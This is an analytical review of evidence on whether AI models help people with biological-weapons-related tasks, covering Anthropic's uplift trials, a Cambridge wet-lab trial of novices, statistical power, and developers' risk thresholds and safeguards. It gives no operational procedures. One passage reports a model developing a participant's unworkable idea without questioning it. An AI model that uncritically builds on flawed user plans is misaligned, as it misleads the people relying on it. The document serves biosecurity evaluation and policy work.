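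| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round, came out at 1.53 under an updated version of the rubric.

These three results are among the best evidence that people gain more from more capable models. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out together, so the passage of time can't explain the difference between them, and they were tested with the same task, grader and comparison group. However, the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released model. The card also doesn't explain what the "±" means. If it is the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the 21-point gap between the two models is 3.7 standard errors and very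 unlikely to be chance. If it is the standard error of each average, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. Opus 4's lead over the internet-only group is more secure, at 6.2 standard errors on the first reading and 2.1 on the second.

The same card also reports the models' own test scores, which can be compared with these gains. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, and Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18. On the VCT, Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7. Neither test ranks the three models in the same order as the gains people made with them. The rankings do match on two long virology tasks that the models carried out alone, using tools, with Opus 4 first and Sonnet 3.7 last. This fits SecureBio's idea of finding benchmarks that can stand in for trials, and it suggests that multi-step tasks may be better candidates than quizzes,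 though three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

Opus 4 more than doubled the average score, but everyone in the trial still made at least one critical error, a mistake that would make the plan fail.

### The trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists six biology tests and no trial with people. Trials resumed with Claude Opus 4.5, with a different task and different participants. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Opus 4.5 reportedly gave a 1.97-fold gain over the internet alone.

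Anthropic repeated the protocol task with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the Mythos Preview card compares the three models. The rubric has 96 points and 18 checks for critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
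| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

The internet-only groups had 11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the later one. The later trial had 28 people in total. It is sometimes described as having 33 participants, but that count includes five runs of the model working alone.

People with Mythos Preview reportedly earned 64% of the available marks, against 37% for the internet-only group, a ratio of 1.73. Anthropic calls this difference significant. No participant produced a complete protocol. The best one with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one with Opus 4.6, and all but two had at least four. Every group would have scored zero if only working protocols had counted. The model brought people closer to a working protocol, but the marks don't measure how much it raised their chance of success. Even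 a perfect score wouldn't establish that, because the procedure is hard to carry out in a real laboratory.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a trained biologist. The five protocols it wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that people wrote with its help. Lack of knowledge could explain the gap between models and users in the novice trial, but the users here had doctoral-level training in biology and still added nothing measurable on average. Five runs are too few, though, to detect a small contribution.

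Anthropic also asked ten doctoral-level biologists to spend up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a catastrophic biological scenario. The card mentions no comparison group, so this exercise can't measure uplift. The outside graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found the results similar to those for earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning its premise, which is another way a strong model can produce a weak result.

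### Why the results don't form a trend

In order of release, the uplift ratios for Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are 1.53, 1.70, 2.53, 1.97 and 1.73. These ratios don't form a trend, because novices writing an acquisition plan and biologists writing a protocol were doing different work, which was scored with different rubrics. The lower ratios after Opus 4 therefore don't show that uplift peaked in 2025 and has fallen since.

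The internet-only scores also cap the ratio at different levels, 4 for Opus 4 and 2.7 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4 closed about 51% of the gap between the internet-only score and full marks, and Mythos Preview closed about 43%. The two results are much closer on this scale, but the tasks still aren't comparable.

Even the three protocol results can't be combined into a trend. Opus 4.6 scores five points higher than Opus 4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet the people using it averaged one more critical failure. The more capable model may have helped less, but its users also had only three days to fit in the 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. With ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could also be chance.

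The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is cleaner because both groups had three days. Average failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, which also had the higher VCT score. However, Anthropic says the Mythos groups used a version with its safeguards removed and doesn't say whether the Opus 4.6 group did. If Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help, part of the improvement comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

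That leaves two usable comparisons, Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. In both, people did better with the stronger model. This supports the claim that uplift rises with capability, but both comparisons come from one company testing its own products on about ten people at a time.

The system cards for the later models offer broader judgements that don't fit on any of these scales. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is stronger than anything it said about Mythos Preview's trials, but it isn't a measured comparison of people with and without the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. If uplift follows general capability, people should gain about as much from Opus 5 as from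 Fable 5, or slightly less. Running the protocol task with both models would test this directly.

Expert judgement has its own weaknesses as a substitute for trials. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusions about that model but objects that they depend heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the conclusions. Even a controlled trial with only a dozen people has a comparison group, which shows what people could have done without the model.

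### Do experts gain more than novices?

Experts might gain more because they ask better questions and catch more mistakes, or novices might gain more because they start out knowing less. The trials provide slight evidence for both possibilities but don't establish either.

OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain for experts than for students, but the experts used a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Anthropic's results appear to show a larger gain for novices, with a ratio of 2.53 for novices using Opus 4 and 1.97 for biologists using the newer Opus 4.5. However, the two groups did different tasks and had different room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues had no experts use models, and their two cohorts of novices can't be used to compare levels of skill either, because they did different tasks.

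The answer also depends on how the gain is measured. Novices in that study went from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT. Suppose that experts, who averaged 22.2% without a model, would reach 50% with one (an invented figure):

| Group | Without a model | With a model | Gain in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Experts | 22.2% | 50% | 27.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

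Experts gain more in percentage points, but novices gain more on both ratios. A report that gave only one of these columns could show either group gaining more, depending on the column.

Several of the specialists who questioned Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them gave a good reason to doubt this, which is that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. A virologist may find a model's chemistry impressive because they can't see what is wrong with it. Novices' reports that a model is useful are suspect for the same reason.

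A trial could test whether novices or experts gain more from a model by giving both groups the same task and randomly assigning each person to work with or without the same model. Detecting a difference between two gains requires about four times as many participants as detecting a single gain of the same size, so a design that needs 60 people to detect uplift would need about 240 to detect an equally large difference in uplift between novices and experts.

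For judging risk, the level people reach may matter more than how much they improve. A novice who goes from 18 critical failures to nine improves far more than a biologist who goes from three to none, but only the biologist then has a protocol that might work. The trials so far can't rule out that a small improvement could give an expert a workable protocol, because they report averages for small groups and none included experts skilled enough to start that close to success.

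## Trials in a physical laboratory

The plans and protocols in Anthropic's trials weren't carried out, so they can't show what happens when someone follows a model's advice in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. A researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, worked with the research nonprofit Active Site to test this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the results of the trial, the largest public one of its kind, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

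### 153 novices and 39 sessions

From June to August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though about half studied a biological science.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The internet-only group could use search engines,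 scientific papers and YouTube, but the organisers blocked chatbots on the devices and the network.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate on its own. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given only the goal of each task. They had to find a method, work out the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

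Participants knew whether they had a model, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after it ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they can't have meant the change to favour either one.

Part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include the three companies that supplied the models. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

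### Four successes against five

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, as did five of the 76 without:

risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 ≈ 0.79

The estimate that having a model made success about a fifth less likely is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

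| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 | 0.76 |

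(The counts for single tasks follow from the published percentages.)

The model group did better on every task except cloning, but the main outcome depended on cloning. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so everyone who produced the virus had completed two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people produced the virus with models and nine without, but only four and five of them, respectively, also succeeded at cloning. If all 14 in the model group had succeeded at cloning, the main result would have been 14 against 5, a significant difference.

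People with models led in virus production partly because more of them passed cell culture and so were allowed to try it. Among those who passed, 26% with models and 21% without produced the virus.

### What a trial of this size can detect

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. For two groups of n people with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a normal approximation is good enough here:

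standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the observed difference must exceed about 1.645 standard errors to be significant. If the real difference were exactly that size, the test would detect it only half the time. For the test to detect it 80% of the time, the real difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.49 in total.

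Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in the trial, and that 20% succeed with a model. With 76 people in each group:

standard error = √(0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.054

2.49 × 0.054 ≈ 0.134, which is the difference between 0.20 and 0.066

The trial therefore had an 80% chance of a significant result only if models tripled the success rate. The same calculation for other rates gives:

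| True success rate with models | Multiple of the internet-only rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 13% | 2 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 80% |
| 33% | 5 | over 99% |

The paper reports similar figures, with 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%).

The trial had less statistical power than planned because fewer participants succeeded than expected. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% in the internet-only group and 40.4% in the model group, a gap that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect with 90% power. Pilot tests and expert advice had made the tasks look easier than they were. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) also overestimated success, predicting rates of 12% and 27%. Detecting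 a doubling of the actual base rate with 80% power would take about 250 people per group.

A null result from this trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and strong evidence against a fivefold gain. The evidence against a fivefold gain is useful because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would associate a gain of that size in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which may explain part of the agreement.

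### The cell-culture result

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. Among all 153 people, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who completed the programme, nearly all by attending at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 (79.7%) succeeded with models and 40 of 64 (62.5%) without, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

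The full analysis deserves more weight because random assignment makes the groups comparable only if everyone stays in the comparison. If access to a model had led struggling participants to keep attending, for example, the people who remained in the two groups would no longer be alike. There is little sign of that here, since the second analysis drops 12 people from one group and 13 from the other, and the risk ratio rises only from 1.25 to 1.28.

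The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test, which also allows for models worsening performance, would give about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each one measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for five outcomes would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.01.

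Like the success rates, the speed results favored the model group. Half of that group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet-only group, and people with models typically needed three attempts instead of four. I read these results together as a probable but modest benefit on one task.

Most participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end of the study. Scoring one standard deviation higher on it was associated with an odds ratio of 1.91 for success at cell culture, which is similar to the odds ratio of about 1.79 for having a model.

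### Pooling the five tasks

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that combined all five tasks. They used a Bayesian hierarchical regression, which assumes that the effect of access to language models varies from task to task around a common average. The regression pulls each task's estimate towards that average, more strongly when the task had few successes and so provides little information by itself. It also estimates each participant's skill level, so that one person who succeeds at all five tasks doesn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

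For the core sequence, including data from the other tasks raises the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). If the regression's assumptions are right, each ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside its interval, and there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all on such a new task.

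A simple count gives a smaller effect. Across the five tasks, the model group succeeded in 150 of 385 possible cases (39%) and the internet-only group in 129 of 380 (34%), a ratio of 1.15. Easy tasks dominate this count, and their ratios have little room to rise. For example, 78% succeeded at micropipetting without a model, so the ratio for that task can't exceed 1.29. Both figures are valid, but they differ because the tasks are weighted differently in each.

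The estimate of 1.42 is also weaker evidence than the main result because it is post hoc: the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, which can unintentionally favour a more interesting answer. They had a good reason to do this, and they chose among four versions of the regression by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But pooling assumes that success at micropipetting or cell culture is evidence about the effect on cloning, where the observed difference went the other way. The 1.42 is a sensible best guess to test in the next trial.

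### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks into fewer steps.) A second regression estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

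A score of 21 or better would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials if the 22 steps were independent coin tosses, but they are far from independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to last to the end, and the same 153 people did all the tasks. A few diligent participants who happened to be in the model group could put it ahead at many steps at once.

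The result also depends on where the steps are set. The researchers preregistered one halfway milestone per task, and ten people in each group reached the one for virus production. The step analysis uses a more lenient criterion for that stage, and the model group did better on it. Some of the other steps are as basic as starting a task or asking for materials.

Even so, getting started is hard for a novice, and the trial lasted only eight weeks. Given more time, people who had got further by the end might have finished.

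### Why strong test scores did not carry over

In the computer trial, Zhang and colleagues found clear gains for novices using models of roughly the same generation. Chat logs, surveys and browsing records from the laboratory trial suggest why it did not show the same gains.

The chat logs show that participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models but struggled with cloning. Cloning required them to analyse DNA sequences and pick matching fragments and reagents, which the models often got wrong. People with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they arrived at a correct request no faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar weakness. In the institute's tests, models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to complete it and, for example, joined the pieces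 in the wrong order.

The users were also part of the problem. Experts write benchmark questions, but a novice may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image. A photograph can give a model information that a beginner can't put into words.

Using the models more did not clearly help. The odds ratio for success at cell culture was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is too wide to rule out a sizeable benefit or some harm. Heavy users may also differ from light users in other ways, since people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help.

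Manual technique seems easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Because both groups had YouTube, whatever they learned from it raised their success rates without creating a difference between them. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think that the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

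Video can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results don't fit the usual argument about tacit knowledge. In this trial, bad information was at least as much of an obstacle as poor manual skill. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, since it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group managed it, and models helped most visibly with this task. Cloning involves more planning and sequence analysis, which should suit a language model, but the models brought no benefit there.

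### Smaller and looser studies

Romero-Severson and colleagues' *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, the only other laboratory study here with a comparison group of people. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

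Of the five people in each group, three with o1 and one without it succeeded at the first attempt. One more in each group succeeded at the second, for totals of four and two. (The paper gives the total without o1 as three, which doesn't match its account of the attempts.) If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least as large as 4 to 2 about 26% of the time. With groups this small, only a result as lopsided as 5 to 1 or 4 to 0 would have been significant. The organisers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised both success rates and may have narrowed the gap.

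The pilot is more informative about how people and models work together in a laboratory. In an earlier version, which used a form of ChatGPT with audio and video, the model kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues call this the "red-button" problem. It seemed to stop with o1, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

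Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. The Cambridge trial shows both the appeal and the risk of this advice. If nobody in its internet-only group had completed the core sequence, five successes in the model group would have been statistically significant. Because five people in the internet-only group did complete it, the model group needed 13. But a very hard task helps only if some people can complete it with a model's help.

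They also argue that formal significance tests make little sense for such studies because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. That is a fair point about a study with ten participants. But random assignment deals with this variation once the groups are large enough, so this is a better argument for bigger trials than against significance tests.

AISI is more positive about laboratory work. It reports that novices in its own studies managed difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no number of participants or success rate, and describes no comparison group. The claim is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the Cambridge study, 69% of novices in the model group succeeded at cell culture, but so did more than half of those with the internet alone. If the study had tested only the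 model group, the 69% success rate might have been attributed to the models.

AISI does report one comparison with an internet-only group, but only for writing protocols. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. No base rate is given, so the absolute improvement is unclear. If 10% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, the odds ratio implies 34% with a model, and if 50% did, it implies 82%. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols can work, but this does not show that novices can carry them out.

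OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a standard cloning procedure. GPT-5 planned the experiments and trained scientists carried them out. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations, the scientists tested them, and the best results went into the next prompt. GPT-5 also proposed 13 changes to a later stage of the procedure in a single round.

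The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change to the later stage, which increased the yield 36-fold by itself. The more original idea increased it 2.6-fold. OpenAI repeated the final comparison three times. This was sensible because picking the best of dozens of single measurements tends to favor lucky results, and many of the promising variations from the early rounds had smaller effects on a second test.

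The standard procedure served as the control, so there is good evidence that the new version worked better in this set-up. But the study can't measure uplift because it had no comparison group of scientists working without GPT-5, who might have found the same or better improvements in the same number of rounds. It does show that a model can contribute to cloning when someone competent follows its instructions and reports the results accurately. The model also wrote the instructions in ABC-Bench's robot runs, and didn't depend on a novice to carry them out.

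### Newer models and trained biologists

Nobody appears to have published a controlled wet-lab trial with models from 2026, or one in which experienced biologists did the work. The Cambridge trial provides little evidence about either case. It used essentially one generation of models, so it can't show whether people achieve more as models improve. Those models are also now well behind, with GPT-5.6 Sol 14 points ahead of o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

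Newer benchmark results can't replace laboratory trials. Before the trial began, o3 had outscored nearly every virologist on an exam, but that did not predict what novices would achieve with it. The same caution applies to the scores OpenAI reports on LabWorkBench, which asks how changes to real laboratory protocols affected the results: 55.8% for GPT-5.5 and 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind.

One reason to expect a different result from a repeat is that newer models are much better at working with sequences on a computer. The 2025 models gave poor help with cloning, largely because they made errors in sequences. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, had a perfect average score on ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task. If newer models get the sequences right, more of the people who can already manage the other two core tasks might complete all three. Novices would still have to ask the right questions and carry out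 the instructions they received.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models, tools and users will improve. The trial left out work that a wrongdoer would have to do, such as setting up a laboratory, buying materials and joining the tasks into one continuous process. Active Site intends to repeat the trial and suggests extending the method to people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students.

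A trial with more skilled participants could also be smaller. If half of them succeeded without a model, about 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise (from 50% to 70%). Detecting the same relative rise from the novices' 6.6% would take about 1,300 per group. Recruiting 140 trained biologists for eight weeks would still be difficult and expensive.

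## How developers turn test results into risk levels

Laboratory trials take months, and the models they test may be out of date when the results appear, so a developer with a new model ready for release has to decide from quicker evidence which safeguards the model needs. The leading developers define risk levels and tie each one to a set of protections. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's rules as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, a stricter set of safeguards applies.

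Test results are difficult to turn into risk levels because developers define the levels by what people could do with a model, while most of their tests measure what the model can do by itself.

### What the levels mean

The best-known level is Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Since October 2024 the term has referred to a set of safeguards rather than a type of model. The safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. In 2025 Anthropic required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic now calls the chemical and biological part of this threshold CB-1, and has a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons.

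OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold. The threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, so a model can cross it without having the dangerous capability.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
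|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, a science degree | Produce and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team with no world-leading specialist | Develop and use a novel weapon, from design to deployment |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
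| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works through tools alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel one |
| Google DeepMind, first critical level | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

The footnotes to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe CB-2 in more detail. The team might have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, while the specialists it lacks might number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon's consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

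A "novice" in these definitions knows more than some of the novices in the trials. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues had studied subjects such as English or film, so their results are weak evidence about the novices OpenAI describes. Participants in the Cambridge laboratory trial are a closer match, since about half of them studied a biological science.

Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the date stops the measured risk from shrinking just because other chatbots have become common. But trials compare people who have a model with people who have today's internet, so their uplift figures don't exactly match either baseline.

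The levels also have different consequences. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development as well, and promises to halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 is milder. It would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but does not promise to take them alone.

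### Who has to prove what

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had to show that this was the case, so a model got ASL-3 safeguards if the evidence was unclear.

OpenAI's procedure leaves more to judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model in scope, with an "indicative threshold" set beforehand for each test. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with everything else it knows. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the level, or ask for deeper research such as a laboratory study. The company's leadership then decides whether to accept the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

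OpenAI does not have to class a model as High when the model scores above an indicative threshold, and it can use that classification without proof that the model would help a novice.

### The decisions so far

| Model | Decision on biology | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out the capability |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
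| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below Google's first critical level | Judged not to have reached it |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | CB-1 as a precaution, CB-2 by expert judgement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1, below CB-2 | Judgement held "with some uncertainty" |

None of these decisions rests on a test result that crossed a risk threshold. In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, below the fivefold mark the company had set for significant additional risk. Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway, as a "precautionary and provisional" step, because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", in the words that Ho and Berg quote. Claude 3 Opus, a year earlier, had not met even the company's most conservative thresholds.

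OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company treated the agent as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro, finding its answers accurate and occasionally usable, but too incomplete to give a significant advantage to groups with low or medium resources.

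Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed the CB-1 threshold, though it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes it. It also noted that Mythos 5 could save even experts a lot of time. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's levels, gives the earlier Claude Mythos Preview a similar verdict of "likely crossed."

The main decision was whether the model had crossed CB-2, which Anthropic called "much less clear and obvious" than for previous models. The strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three pairs with a generalist outperformed all the pairs with a specialist on scientific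 quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days for what these pairs did in 16 hours.

Anthropic takes this to suggest that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are weak evidence for that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and the same result could easily occur if specialists had a modest advantage. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement.

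Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, which was evidence that it had not crossed the risk threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class experts, though it might now do so in a few areas. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success.

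The safeguards were stricter than this verdict required. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers restricting advanced biology, and kept the full biological capabilities for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic thus treated CB-2 much as it had treated ASL-3 the year before, acting before the evidence was clear, but this time it recorded the threshold as not crossed. The risk levels did not change between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so they don't reflect the change in what users could ask.

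Anthropic reached the same verdicts for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and kept the same biological safeguards for its public version, Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's newest evidence on the Critical level comes from four prediction tests, on which GPT-6 Astra reached none of the preliminary thresholds. The tests measure abilities close to those that define Critical, so the results are a reason to place Astra below that level in biology. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. Anthropic had used the same "could not rule out" wording about biology fifteen months earlier.

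### What a precautionary level tells a reader

Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables novices to make weapons, so developers have to infer the risk from exams, plans and harmless stand-in tasks. As models improve, this evidence stops being enough to rule out the risk long before it is enough to prove it. A precautionary classification means that the developer can no longer rule out the risk. Neither "High" nor "CB-1" is a finding that novices can now make weapons.

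The precaution may still have been necessary. An unneeded safeguard blocks some research and annoys some biologists, but a missed capability could do far more harm. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. The report also concludes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The laboratory trials support that conclusion, since the models' excellent exam scores did not carry over to novices at the bench. Nobody has shown how often tests make the opposite error and underestimate real-world risk.

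The misuse attempts that Anthropic has described involve a different group from the one CB-1 covers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company stopped several attempts in 2026 by scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons, though it could not always tell weapons work from legitimate medicine. Anthropic added that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that newer models are. The ASL-3 decision for Opus 4 could still have been right, because it concerned people with basic training. But Anthropic's account suggests that risk levels written around novices can leave out the users best placed to benefit.

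### Rules for when to test

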